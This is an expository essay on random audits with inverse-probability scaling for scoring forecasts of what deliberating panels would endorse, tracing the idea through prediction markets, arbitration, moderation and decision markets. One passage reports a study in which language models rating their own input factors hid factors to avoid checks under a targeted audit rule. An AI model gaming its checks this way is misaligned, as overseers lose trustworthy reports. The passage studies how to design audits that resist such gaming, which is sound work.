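# Scoring forecasts of considered judgment by auditing a random few

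## The problem of forecasts that are too costly to check, and the proposal to audit a few

An endorsement forecast is a probability that a group of people would endorse a claim or a choice after deliberating on it. For example, someone might give a probability of 0.8 that a cross-section of a city's residents would back a charge for driving into the centre if they had a few days to read briefings, question experts and argue. A mayor could use that forecast because it estimates what residents would think if they looked into the matter, whereas an opinion poll records what they think today, when most of them haven't.

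The forecast may never be checked. Anyone can check a rain forecast for free because the weather happens anyway, but the residents' considered view exists only if somebody recruits them, prepares the briefings and pays for everyone's time. A city with a thousand such questions will do this for only a handful, so a forecaster could write down any number for the rest at no risk. One proposed remedy is to draw a small random sample of the questions, hold the deliberation only for those, and raise the rewards on them to make up for the questions that nobody checks.

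### Rewarding honesty when every question gets an answer

A panel of people deliberates on a claim and reaches a verdict x, which is 1 if they endorse the claim and 0 if they don't. A scoring rule is a formula that computes a reward from a forecast and an outcome. For example, the quadratic score pays 1 − (r − x)² dollars for a forecast r, so someone who forecasts 0.8 earns 96 cents if the panel endorses the claim and 36 cents if it doesn't.

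A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected reward, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it. The quadratic score is strictly proper. For a forecaster who believes that the chance of endorsement is q and who reports r, the expected reward in dollars is:

q × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − r²]

= 1 − q + 2qr − r²

= 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r equals q and costs the forecaster money otherwise. A forecaster whose belief is 0.8 earns 84 cents on average by reporting it honestly, 80 cents by reporting 1, and 75 cents by reporting 0.5. This assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average reward, which is harmless for sums this small but much less so when rewards become large and rare.

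### Twenty panels for a thousand questions

To audit a forecast question is to convene a panel on it, so that the forecast can earn a score. The chance that a given question goes to a panel is its audit probability, written p. The design then runs as follows:

1. Forecasters submit a probability for every question and cannot change it afterwards.
2. The organiser draws the questions for audit at random, with an audit probability that everyone knows in advance.
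3. A panel meets on each drawn question and reaches a verdict.
4. The organiser scores the forecasts on the drawn questions, multiplies each score by 1/p and pays out. Forecasts on the other questions earn nothing.

Forecasters must submit all their forecasts before the audited questions are drawn. A forecaster who knew the draw would study those questions and guess at the rest. The scheme exists for the sake of those other forecasts, which people will have to rely on without ever seeing a panel's verdict.

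The multiplication in step 4 is inverse-probability scaling. With 1,000 questions and an audit probability of 2 percent, there are 20 panels and the multiplier is 50. For a forecaster who believes and reports a probability of 0.8 on every question, an audited question pays $48 if the panel endorses the claim and $18 if it doesn't. If 16 of the 20 panels endorse, which is what her beliefs imply on average, she collects 16 × 48 + 4 × 18 = 840 dollars. She could expect the same total if the organiser convened all 1,000 panels and paid her an average of 84 cents per question.

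Without the scaling, 0.8 would still be her best answer, because shrinking every possible reward by the same factor doesn't change which one is largest. But she would have less reason to make an effort. Suppose she has to read up on a question to reach her 0.8 and would otherwise write 0.5. With scaled audits, the reading gains her an average of 9 cents a question, or $90 over the whole set, the same as if every question had a panel. With unscaled audits, it gains her an average of $1.80 over the whole set.

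A uniform audit gives every question the same chance of being audited, whatever anyone forecast. A targeted audit uses the forecasts to choose questions, for instance those on which forecasters disagree most. Several of the people who proposed auditing a few questions wanted a targeted audit or left the choice open.

### Earlier versions in science, law and online moderation

The scaling goes back at least to Hanson (1990). *Could Gambling Save Science* proposed markets in which people bet on disputed scientific claims until an agreed judge settles the bets. A small market can't afford a judge. In Hanson's example, a market holds $10, the judge wants $5, and the rules cap the judge's fee at a tenth of the market's money. The organisers therefore gamble the $10 for a chance at $50. If they lose, every bet becomes worthless and nobody needs a judge. If they win, every bet is worth five times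 as much and the market can pay the judge. At fair odds they have a one in five chance of winning, so this amounts to an audit probability of 20 percent with rewards multiplied by five. Hanson called it an "audit lottery", credited it to an earlier source, and added that investors who disliked the extra risk could insure themselves by betting on the other side of the same lottery.

The law professor Michael Abramowicz later spelled out the multiplier in *Predictive Decisionmaking* (2006), which proposed a way to make private arbitrators decide cases as courts would. A random number generator sends one arbitration in ten to a court. If the court agrees with the arbitrator, the government pays the arbitrator ten times the fee; if it disagrees, the arbitrator pays the government the same amount. An arbitrator who sees an 80 percent chance of agreement can expect 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10),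 or 0.6 of a fee per case, and does best to rule whichever way the court is more likely to rule. Because the arbitrator gives a ruling rather than a probability, the scheme reveals which outcome the arbitrator thinks is more likely, but not how sure the arbitrator is.

Abramowicz took the multiplier from the economics of punitive damages, where a wrongdoer who often escapes detection should pay more when caught. The same article also discusses the opinion letters in which lawyers assure clients that, say, a tax arrangement is legal. Most such letters never come before a court. One could fine a lawyer who wrote a wrong letter the fee divided by the chance that a court would ever review it. But somebody would have to estimate that chance after the event, and hindsight would distort the estimate. A lottery avoids this problem because the organiser sets the chance and everyone knows it. Abramowicz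 also saw a drawback, which is that the risk to arbitrators would be so high that only a few firms, large enough to spread it over many cases, would stay in the business.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed using random review to moderate online comments. *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About* (Buterin, 2015) imagines a Reddit where upvotes and downvotes are bets in prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay out if something happens, so the price of a claim tracks the probability that traders give it. Each comment has its own market, which its author opens with a compulsory bet that the comment is good, and comments with high prices appear more prominently. In 99 percent of cases nothing further happens. In the other 1 percent, a "meta-moderation panel" votes on the comment,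 and the bettors win or lose according to how well they predicted the vote. In one variant, every comment goes to a small part of a large panel. In another, the chance of review rises with the amount of betting, so the audit is no longer uniform.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a proposal with the same aim, which Dai (2016) compared with Buterin's in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*. In both, trusted moderators examine a small subset of comments carefully, and a cheaper method predicts what they would say about the rest. Buterin's version uses bettors, while Christiano's uses a machine-learning model that works mainly from users' votes. Dai suggested letting the model set the opening odds and letting people bet against it where they think it errs, with moderators reviewing the comments that provoke the most disagreement. Christiano replied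 in the comments under Dai's post that his scheme is a special case of Buterin's, because an algorithm can trade in the market like anyone else. He also saw no theoretical minimum to the number of comments a moderator must judge, so a moderator who charged a very large sum per comment might still be affordable if they judged very few.

In a later version of the proposal, Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), a moderator named Doug has time to judge fewer than one post in ten thousand, and people who bet on any other post get their money back. Winnings are not multiplied to make up for the refunds, so the expected profit is small. Someone who expects to make 10 cents per dollar staked when Doug rules can expect about a thousandth of a cent per dollar across all their bets, and would have to tie up enormous stakes for a day or two to earn much. Buterin hoped that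 spammers who upvote their own posts would supply the winnings for everyone else. He worried more that Doug could bet on a verdict he was about to give, so he preferred to give the role to a DAO, a "decentralised autonomous organisation" whose many members vote through a blockchain and would find it hard to collude.

Two other proposals from 2018 concern research papers. In one, a reviewer called Samantha scores papers from 1 to 10, and many people trust her scores, but there are far more papers than she can read. Other people therefore spend a month forecasting her scores on 100 papers, and then Samantha scores 10 of them chosen at random. A reviewer could use the time saved to judge more carefully, perhaps spending 40 hours on each selected paper instead of 4. Forecasters might also send Samantha summaries of their arguments, which could speed up her work or bias it.

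The other proposal is also Hanson's. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, he suggested giving every scientific paper a small chance of being evaluated by historians some 30 years later. The historians would rank it against its contemporaries by how important its topic was, how true and novel its claims turned out to be, and how much influence it had or could have had. Several groups might do this without knowing about one another, and the median would be the official rank. Until then, people would trade assets that pay in proportion to a function of that rank if the paper is chosen for evaluation. Traders wouldn't have to wait 30 years, since they could sell to someone else sooner. There would also be perhaps a one-in-three chance that a later generation re-examines the historians' work. As a first step, Hanson suggested hiring historians to rank random papers from 30 to 300 years ago and seeing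 how far separate teams agree.

By November 2024, in *From prediction markets to info finance*, Buterin was calling this whole family of schemes distilled human judgement and crediting the idea to Hanson. A community has a slow, expensive procedure whose judgements it trusts. For each decision it opens a market on what that procedure would conclude, and it runs the procedure in about one case in ten thousand, chosen at random, by trading volume or by a mixture of the two. Buterin left several options open for the other cases. Returning everyone's money is safe. Paying whichever side the price favours is much less safe, because nearly all the rewards would go to people who guessed the crowd's opinion, regardless of what the trusted procedure would have concluded.

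Buterin had in mind uses ranging from social media to the funding of public goods. A member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff has since developed the idea in *Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, which explains it with the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and grades 100 of them. The paper also invites entries to two competitions, one of them for Deep Funding, an effort to allocate money among open-source software projects. According to ForkLog, Buterin described the same division of labour on 2 February 2026, writing that most future mechanisms of this kind will combine something like a prediction market with a separate body that sets preferences and has no financial stake.

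### From quality to values

Samantha and Hanson's historians judge how good a piece of research is, the moderators judge comments, and the bets of 1990 concern scientific fact. Fewer of these proposals cover judgements about what ought to happen, such as the one the residents' panel has to make on the traffic charge. The Samantha proposal lists human value judgements among its possible uses, but warns that much of the difficulty would be getting people to agree on an evaluation process for moral questions. Buterin's 2024 essay extends to collective choices, suggesting that a DAO could let markets predict most of its votes and hold only a few.

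Abramowicz had made value judgements the main subject well before that, in his book *Predictocracy*. *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging*, a law blog's announcement of the book, describes its most ambitious idea, "normative markets", which forecast the normative assessment of a decision maker who will later be drawn at random from a group. In Abramowicz's illustration, the group acts on the market's forecast immediately. A lottery then selects one decision in ten for a real evaluation, and traders on the other nine get their money back. This is the earliest of these proposals to combine value judgements with a random audit, and it lacks only the multiplier that Abramowicz had already used for arbitrators. It also has an advantage he had claimed for predictive schemes in general. Forecasters who don't know which decision maker will be chosen have to average over all of them, so one eccentric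 verdict does little harm.

Hanson, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, was unconvinced. He argued that legislators pander to voters' illusions, so a market that forecasts what a legislator will later say also forecasts the pandering. He would rather have people vote on what they value and let markets estimate which policies deliver it. His objection is strong if the aim is to find out what a policy will do, but weaker if the aim is to forecast what people would endorse, since a forecast of a panel's view can be accurate even when the panel is mistaken. However, the mayor wants the forecast because she thinks deliberation improves judgement. If the panels come out of it with the same misconceptions they brought in, the forecast is no more useful to her than the poll.

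In his 1990 paper, Hanson thought that opinion on scientific questions usually converges as evidence accumulates, but doubted that opinion on questions such as the morality of abortion would converge as reliably. An endorsement forecast can still be correct when some disagreement remains. If four panels in five would back the traffic charge, the right forecast is 0.8, though a single verdict is then weaker evidence of the forecaster's skill.

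In his 2018 version, Buterin limited the market more strictly. He wanted it to catch only obvious spam and scams, because decisions on more subjective cases should reflect the community's opinion, which people express by voting. Bets show only what people expect a moderator to say. Someone who bets on the panel's verdict about the traffic charge may well oppose the charge, so the mayor has good reason not to count the forecasts as votes, even if they are good forecasts.

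## Why a random draw keeps honest forecasting optimal

In the earlier example, the organiser convened panels for only 20 of the 1,000 questions, and the forecaster could expect the same $840 as if all 1,000 panels had been convened. If the draw meets a few conditions, inverse-probability scaling gives the same expected reward as a verdict on every question would, under any scoring rule and any uniform audit.

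### The expected reward

Let A be 1 if a question goes to a panel and 0 if it doesn't, and let S(r, x) be the score for a forecast r and a verdict x. With scaling, the forecaster receives (A/p) × S(r, x). She knows neither A nor x when she writes her forecast, so she has to average over both:

expected reward = p × (1/p) × [average of S(r, x) when A = 1] + (1 − p) × 0

= average of S(r, x) when A = 1

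= average of S(r, x)

In the first step, the p and the 1/p cancel. The second step holds if A is independent of the report and the verdict. The forecaster then learns nothing about the panel's verdict from the fact that a question was selected for audit, so she expects the same score on it as on any similar question.

The last line is her expected score if every question had a panel. The audit doesn't change the expected score of any report, so it can't change which report is best. A strictly proper rule therefore stays strictly proper for a forecaster who cares only about her average payoff.

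The draws for different questions don't have to be independent, because the expected total is the sum of the expected rewards even if the draws depend on one another. The organiser can therefore draw exactly 20 questions out of 1,000, or divide all 1,000 into 50 blocks of 20 and draw one block. Either way, each question has a 2 percent chance of being drawn.

Survey statisticians have long used the same method. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with samples in which some units are more likely to appear than others. To estimate a population total, one divides each sampled value by its chance of being sampled and adds up the results. A forecaster's payout uses the same calculation to give an unbiased estimate of what she would have earned from a full set of panels.

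The cancellation also appears in work on decision markets, where people forecast what would happen under each of several actions. The decision maker takes only one action, so forecasts about the others can't be checked against an outcome. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues had the decision maker choose at random and divided the score by the probability of choosing that action. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, extended this to markets where people trade securities. A winning security pays $1 divided by the probability of choosing the action that was taken, instead of $1.

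### What the multiplier adds

Under a uniform audit, 0.8 was the forecaster's best answer even without the multiplier, because the audit only multiplies the expected score by the constant p. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) states the general rule that a proper scoring rule stays proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome.

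Properness guarantees that no report beats the honest one on average, but not that other reports do much worse. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the extreme case of an expert who always receives $5. That scheme is proper, but it gives the expert no real reason to be accurate. An unscaled audit with a small p is strictly proper, but it gives little more reason. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 1 loses 4 cents on average with scaling, and less than a tenth of a cent without it.

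A loss this small matters once the forecaster has some other interest in the forecast. Suppose a bus company that would gain from the traffic charge offers her 2 cents times the probability she reports. With scaled rewards, she gives up (r − 0.8)² dollars on average by reporting r, so she does best to report 0.81. Without scaling, she gives up only 0.02 × (r − 0.8)² dollars, so she does best to report 1. The decision-market proofs don't cover outside payments like this.

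The effort of research also competes with the reward. Under a strictly proper rule, reading about a question can only help a forecaster. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the reason to the statistician Leonard Savage. An honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of her belief, meaning that its graph curves upwards. If research might move her belief up or down, the average of her expected scores at the possible new beliefs is therefore higher than her expected score at the current one. For the quadratic score, the expected score at belief q is 1 − q + q² dollars, and the average gain from research is the average squared change in belief. Someone who starts at 0.5 and expects reading to move her to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, gains an average of 0.3² dollars, which is the 9 cents of the earlier example.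 If reading would move her by only 0.05 either way, she gains a quarter of a cent.

Let g be this gain and e the cost of the research. If a panel judges every question, research is worthwhile when g exceeds e. With unscaled audits, it is worthwhile only when p × g exceeds e, because the better forecast earns something only if the question is drawn for an audit. Scaling restores the original condition that g exceeds e. For example, if reading costs 3 cents' worth of effort and gains 9 cents, it is worthwhile under unscaled audits only if the audit probability is above one third, whereas with scaling a probability of 2 percent is enough.

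*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives the unscaled condition for students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant checks some of the grades, and the students receive a fixed reward on the rest. The paper derives the lowest checking rate p at which careful, honest grading is each student's best strategy whatever the others do. At that rate, p times the extra reward from careful grading just offsets the effort it takes. The paper holds the reward for a checked grade constant as p varies. If the reward can grow as checks become rarer, there is no minimum, and any positive p is enough as long as g exceeds e. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) makes the related point that when effort is no burden, checking any positive share of the work is enough to support honest, high-effort reports.

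Scaling restores the incentive that full resolution would have given, but that incentive may have been weak. At $20 an hour, a gain of 9 cents pays for 16 seconds of reading. To make half an hour of reading worthwhile, the organiser would have to raise the stakes from $1 to more than $111 per question. At an audit probability of 2 percent, the top reward on an audited question would then exceed $5,500.

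The multiplier also makes questions count equally when their audit probabilities differ. Suppose panels on tax take a week and panels on transport take a day, so the organiser audits 1 percent of 500 tax questions and 10 percent of 500 transport questions. Without scaling, an hour of research on transport raises a forecaster's expected score ten times as much as an equally useful hour on tax, so sensible forecasters will neglect tax. A ranking of forecasters by raw score would also draw on 50 transport questions but only 5 tax questions. With multipliers of 100 for tax and 10 for transport, each topic counts as 500 questions. Horvitz and Thompson addressed this problem of unequal chances.

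Adding a fixed payment for each question that has no panel would do no harm, since it doesn't depend on the forecast. Paying forecasters for agreeing with one another is riskier. Gao and colleagues compared fixed payments with schemes that reward agreement on unchecked work, and found that under natural assumptions none of those schemes needed less checking than fixed payments did. Students grading an essay can agree by glancing at its length or counting its grammatical mistakes. Forecasters could agree by copying the latest opinion poll, and the audits would then have to outweigh the rewards for copying as well as the effort of research.

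### How the result fails

**Every question needs some chance of an audit.** If forecasters know that the organiser will never convene a panel on the mayor's pet project, every forecast about it earns the same, so they lose nothing by writing whatever pleases the mayor. Chen and colleagues proved the corresponding result for decision markets, where no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best unless every action has a positive chance of being chosen. The chance can be tiny, but the rewards then become very large. At Buterin's rate of one case in ten thousand, a score worth up to $1 becomes a payment of up to $10,000.

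Forecasters don't need to know the audit probability p, however. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that scaling removes p from the expected payoff, so forecasters who care only about their average payoff need only trust that p is above zero. This is another advantage of scaling, since without it they would need to know p to tell how much research is worth doing.

**Forecasters can foresee the draw.** Suppose the organiser picks questions with a partly predictable computer program, and a forecaster narrows the 1,000 questions down to 40 that contain all 20 audits. Each of the 40 now has a one in two chance of being audited, but the multiplier is still 50, so reading up on one gains her an average of $2.25 instead of 9 cents. She makes $90 by reading about 40 questions, as much as an honest competitor makes by reading about all 1,000. Her forecasts on the other 960 earn nothing whatever she writes.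 Closing the forecasts before the draw doesn't prevent this, so the organiser should also use a public lottery whose numbers nobody can know in advance. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a scheme in which jurors evaluate some software projects. It compares traders who don't know which projects will come up to students who must study every topic in case it appears in the exam.

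**If the draw is related to the likely verdict,** the last step of the proof fails, and the forecaster does best to report the chance of endorsement among audited questions. Suppose that after the forecasts close, some proposals draw protests, and the organiser gives those a 4 percent chance of an audit because they make livelier panels, and the others 1 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that panels reject exactly the proposals that drew protests. A forecaster who thinks a proposal has a 0.8 chance of endorsement should expect audited endorsements and audited rejections in the ratio 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 4, which is one to one. Her best report is therefore 0.5, and applying a fixed multiplier to the scores will not change that.

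Dividing each score by the question's actual chance of being audited makes honest forecasting optimal again. If the organiser multiplies by 25 where there were protests and by 100 elsewhere, the forecaster's expected reward is again 0.8 × S(r, 1) + 0.2 × S(r, 0), so she should report 0.8. In this case scaling is needed for honesty as well as for effort. It works only if the organiser ran a real lottery with known chances, because the multipliers are calculated from those chances. This correction is less straightforward when the chances depend on the forecasts themselves.

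Auditing transport questions with higher probability than tax questions doesn't distort the forecasts in this way. The forecaster already knows a question's topic when she writes her forecast, so learning that a transport question was selected would tell her nothing more about the verdict.

Even after a fair draw, if the organiser drops questions whose panels break up without a verdict, forecasters will aim at the chance of endorsement given that a panel finishes. Panels are more likely to break up over bitterly disputed questions, which may also be more likely to end in rejection. The organiser could convene a second panel on the same question, or announce beforehand how an unfinished panel counts.

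**Forecasters doubt that the organiser will carry out the audit.** Once a city has its 1,000 forecasts, it has little reason to spend money on panels. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the city will cancel all the panels, regardless of her answers, honest forecasting is still her best strategy, but research is worth half as much to her.

Doubts about large payments are more damaging. Suppose the forecaster who is due $48 or $18 on an audited question thinks the city will never pay more than $40. A forecast of about 0.55 already pays her about $40 if the panel endorses, and a higher forecast only reduces her payment if the panel rejects. She therefore does best to report about 0.55, from which she expects nearly $39 on an audited question, against $35.60 from the honest 0.8. An organiser who wants honest forecasts should set aside enough money for the largest possible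 payments and the panels before anyone submits a forecast.

### Forecasting the verdict, mistakes included

Even when all of this goes right, a forecaster earns money for predicting what the panel actually concludes. Suppose she thinks a careful panel would endorse the traffic charge with probability 0.8, but expects real panels to reach the wrong conclusion one time in ten, in either direction. She should then report the probability of an actual endorsement, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If she instead expects slanted briefings to turn half of the would-be rejections into endorsements, she should report 0.9. More audits won't correct these errors, because every panel is subject to the same fault.

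A mayor who knew how often panels err could work back from 0.74 to 0.8. She will rarely know that, and if she could measure the slant in the briefings, she would do better to rewrite them. She can roughly gauge the random error from how often two panels on the same question agree, but that wouldn't reveal a slant that affects both.

Yeung and colleagues noticed the same problem with their jurors. Well-informed traders would build the jurors' expected bias into the price, so they suggest hiding who the jurors are until trading ends. They expect that prices would then settle at the project's true value. This seems right for the quirks of individual jurors, but it doesn't help with a bias that most possible jurors share, since a trader can anticipate that without knowing who the jurors are.

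The panel shouldn't see the forecasts before it reaches a verdict. Suppose a published forecast of 1 would impress the panellists enough to raise the chance of endorsement from 0.8 to 0.9. The forecaster could then expect 90 cents by reporting 1, but 84 cents by honestly reporting 0.8, which wouldn't influence the panel. She would have the same incentive to exaggerate if a panel judged every question, so the random draw doesn't create or remove the problem.

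## Auditing the forecasts that look doubtful

A mayor who can convene 20 panels of residents for 1,000 questions will want to use them where the forecasts are near even or forecasters disagree, rather than where every forecaster gives 0.98. Dai wanted to choose comments for review in the same way. Dentosal (2024) describes a similar scheme for courts in *Scaling prediction markets with meta-markets* and credits the idea to Hanson. Prediction markets forecast the rulings, and the court hears a random sample of cases, weighted towards the uncertain ones. Under such rules the chance of an audit depends on the forecast, so a forecaster who knows the rule can change her own chance of being scored by changing her forecast.

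### What a forecaster gains by looking unsure

Suppose the organiser audits 10 percent of the questions with forecasts between 0.3 and 0.7, and 2 percent of all others. A forecaster believes that a panel would endorse the traffic charge with probability 0.8. If the organiser pays the plain quadratic score on audited questions, her expected rewards in dollars are:

reporting 0.8: 0.02 × 0.84 = 0.0168

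reporting 0.7: 0.10 × 0.83 = 0.083

Lying lowers her expected score by one cent but makes an audit five times as likely, so she earns about five times as much. A fixed multiplier of 50 doesn't help, because it raises both amounts by the same factor. Even someone certain of endorsement would earn 9.1 cents by reporting 0.7 and only 2 cents by reporting 1. A forecast of 0.7 could then come from anyone with a belief of 0.7 or more.

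The organiser also loses control of the budget. If 800 of the 1,000 honest forecasts lie outside the band, she expects to convene 36 panels. Once the forecasters who made those 800 move their forecasts to the edge of the band, she has to convene about 100.

A gradual rule has the same fault. For example, the audit probability for a forecast of r might be 0.4 × r × (1 − r), which is 10 percent at 0.5 and falls smoothly to zero at 0 and 1. The forecaster who believes 0.8 then does best by reporting about 0.57.

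### Penalties push the other way

Now suppose the organiser charges forecasters for their errors. An audited forecast costs (r − x)² dollars and an unaudited one costs nothing, so forecasters want to avoid audits. The forecaster who believes 0.8 has no reason to enter the band, but someone who believes 0.6 has a good reason to leave it. Reporting 0.6 costs him 0.10 × 0.24 dollars on average, or 2.4 cents, while reporting 0.71 costs him 0.02 × 0.2521 dollars, or about half a cent. If everyone in his position reports 0.71, the questions the mayor most wanted to find will no longer look doubtful.

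The quadratic reward is this penalty plus a fixed dollar. The extra dollar does not change the best forecast under a uniform audit, but under a targeted audit forecasters receive it only when a panel meets, so they shift their forecasts to make a panel more likely.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found both distortions in a related problem. A language model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. To check a rating, the researchers replace that part several times and count how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that frequency. Since each check requires running the model several times, the obvious rule is to check the parts the model rates as important.

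The researchers computed which ratings would be best for a simulated agent in 4,000 cases. When the chance of a check was proportional to the rating, the agent rated 36.9 percent of the factors as having no influence, which avoided checks on them. When the researchers added a bonus for each rated factor they checked, the agent instead exaggerated factors that had no influence, typically rating them at about 0.39. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the rating, every rating was truthful. Two other strictly proper scoring rules gave the same pattern.

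A real forecaster may not calculate the best lie, as a simulated agent does. Zhang and colleagues also gave five commercial language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly hid factors under the proportional rule and reported truthfully under the independent one. When the models had only a description of the rule, they followed the incentives much less closely. Forecasters might therefore not exploit a flawed rule until someone publishes the expected payoffs.

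Their remedy was to spread a tenth of the checking budget evenly over all factors, regardless of the ratings. About 98 percent of the simulated agent's ratings were then truthful. This remedy is less promising for endorsement forecasts, because the example above already has a minimum audit probability of 2 percent and forecasters can still gain by misreporting. Repeated checks also reduce the part of the penalty that is due to chance, but a panel gives only a single yes or no, so a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 24 cents per audit even when he reports honestly. A forecaster who believes 0.69 adds only about a hundredth of a cent to that expected penalty by reporting 0.701, so he has a reason to do so if it lowers the audit probability even slightly.

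### Dividing by the probability that applied

The organiser can fix both distortions by dividing each score by the forecast's audit probability, which means multiplying by 10 inside the band and by 50 outside it. The forecaster who believes 0.8 can then expect to earn 84 cents by reporting 0.8 and 83 cents by reporting 0.7. With penalties, the forecaster who believes 0.6 can expect to pay 24 cents by reporting 0.6 and about 25 cents by reporting 0.71.

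The argument for uniform audits carries over with one change. Let p(r, z) be the audit probability when the forecast is r, and let z stand for everything else that the organiser used to set it, such as other people's forecasts. Then:

expected reward given z = p(r, z) × [1/p(r, z)] × [average of S(r, x) given z]

= average of S(r, x) given z

Averaging over z gives the score she would expect if every question had a panel. The forecast still changes the audit probability, but the multiplier changes in inverse proportion. The organiser must calculate p(r, z) before the draw and then run a real lottery with that probability.

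The general theorem comes from decision markets, where the forecasts influence which action the decision maker takes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers. The market puts developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60 percent and developer B's at 80 percent. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 percent. If he reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because he hasn't improved the forecast for B. If he reports 70 percent for A but falsely reports less than that for B, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving the forecast for A.

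The random choice and inverse weights from the previous section fix this, as long as every action has a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. Chen and colleagues also proved that every strictly proper scheme must apply the inverse weight to the part of the score that depends on the outcome, though it can add amounts that depend only on the forecast. In their later journal article, they add that the decision maker doesn't need to set a rule in advance. She can read the final forecasts, choose any set of positive probabilities, and use their inverses as the weights. The mayor could therefore look at the forecasts before deciding where to make audits more likely.

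An audit needs only the weighting part of this result, because the draw affects which forecasts the organiser checks, not what the city does. A manager who runs a proper decision market must sometimes hire the developer she thinks is slower, and Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe her promise to do that. An unlucky draw in an audit only means that a panel spends its time on an easy question. A decision maker takes exactly one action, so the probabilities must add up to one, whereas audit probabilities add up to the expected number of panels. The journal article's own analogy, an overworked teaching assistant who marks one randomly chosen question from each exam, describes an audit rather than a decision.

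Organisers don't need the weights if an audit reveals the exact truth. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers students who report their own marks, between 0 and 1, and might have to retake the exam under supervision. In one version, anyone who reports 0.5 or less receives 0.5 without a check. A student who reports 0.8 has to retake the exam with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent, and gets zero if the reported mark turns out to be false. A liar who reports 0.8 therefore expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, so lying gains nothing. But this works only if the check exposes every lie, and a panel that rejects the traffic charge doesn't prove that a forecast of 0.8 was dishonest.

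### Payments and choices that the division cannot repair

A fixed payment for every question without a panel is harmless under a uniform audit, but here it can reward misreporting. Suppose the payment is 20 cents. The man who believes 0.6 raises his chance of receiving it from 90 to 98 percent by reporting 0.71, which gains him 1.6 cents and costs him 1.2 cents of expected score. The organiser can remove this incentive by paying the 20 cents on every question, with or without a panel.

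Paying according to the forecast itself is much worse. In the court scheme that Dentosal describes, cases that never reach the court are settled at the market's prediction. A trader who pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.95 makes a hearing less likely and also sets the payout if there is no hearing. If she bought at an average of 70 cents, she makes 25 cents on each unit as long as the price holds and the court doesn't hear the case. Dentosal expects other traders to correct manipulated prices, and quotes Hanson's argument that manipulation attracts better-informed traders. But those traders will also usually be paid the final price rather than according to a ruling, so they have to guess what the others will do.

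The division is also impossible if someone picks which forecasts to audit, because nobody can calculate a forecast's multiplier without knowing its chance of being picked. The proposal with the reviewer Samantha discusses letting her read the forecasts first and challenge the most questionable ones. It suggests that this could be more efficient than a random draw, but warns that forecasters may concentrate on the forecasts they expect her to select. Samantha could still use her judgement by assigning each forecast a probability of selection, letting a lottery decide, and scaling the rewards to match.

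### Where more panels would steady the rewards

As long as every forecast has some chance of being audited, honest forecasting is optimal for someone who cares only about the average reward. The organiser can therefore choose the audit probabilities for another purpose, such as making rewards depend less on which forecasts happen to be audited.

If the organiser audits a question with probability p, the scaled reward is S/p when the audit happens and zero otherwise. Its expected square is m/p, where m is the expected value of S². The variance is m/p minus the square of the expected score, and only m/p depends on p. If the organiser decides independently whether to audit each question, the variance of the total reward depends on the audit probabilities only through the sum of the m/p terms.

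Let c be the cost of a panel on a given question. The organiser wants to minimise the sum of m/p while keeping the expected cost, which is the sum of c × p, within the budget. A small increase in p reduces m/p at a rate of m/p² and costs c per unit of probability. At the best allocation, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally on every question, so m/(c × p²) must be the same for all of them. This gives:

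p proportional to √(m/c)

No probability can exceed one, so any question for which the formula gives more than that gets a certain panel.

If a panel on tax costs four times as much as one on transport, and the expected squared scores are equal, then tax questions should have half the audit probability of transport questions. With 500 questions of each kind and a budget that would pay for ten panels on each, the formula gives about 17 transport panels and 8 tax panels, which lowers the sum of m/p by 10 percent.

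With the squared score and equal costs, the formula audits confident forecasts more often than doubtful ones, the opposite of what the mayor had in mind. An honest forecaster who believes 0.5 always scores 0.75, so m is about 0.56. For a belief of 0.8, m is 0.76, and for certainty it is 1. The formula therefore audits certain forecasts at four-thirds the rate of 0.5 forecasts. Suppose forecasters give 0.5 on half the questions and are practically certain on the rest. Auditing the 0.5 forecasts at 10 percent and the others at 2 percent more than doubles the variance compared with a uniform audit of the same number of questions. Compared with the uniform audit, the best allocation reduces the sum of m/p by only 2 percent, so a uniform audit is nearly ideal.

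The mayor's plan makes more sense if she pays people only for improving on a reference forecast made independently of them. The reward is then the difference between the two scores. If the forecaster and the reference agree, that difference is zero and an audit can't show which is better. Before scaling, a forecaster who believes 0.8 gains 21 cents or loses 39 cents against a reference forecast of 0.5. Against a reference of 0.75, the forecaster gains about 2 cents or loses about 8. If panel costs are equal, the formula gives the first question more than six times the audit probability of the second. Disagreement with the reference is therefore a good reason to audit a forecast, but being near 0.5 is not a good reason in itself.

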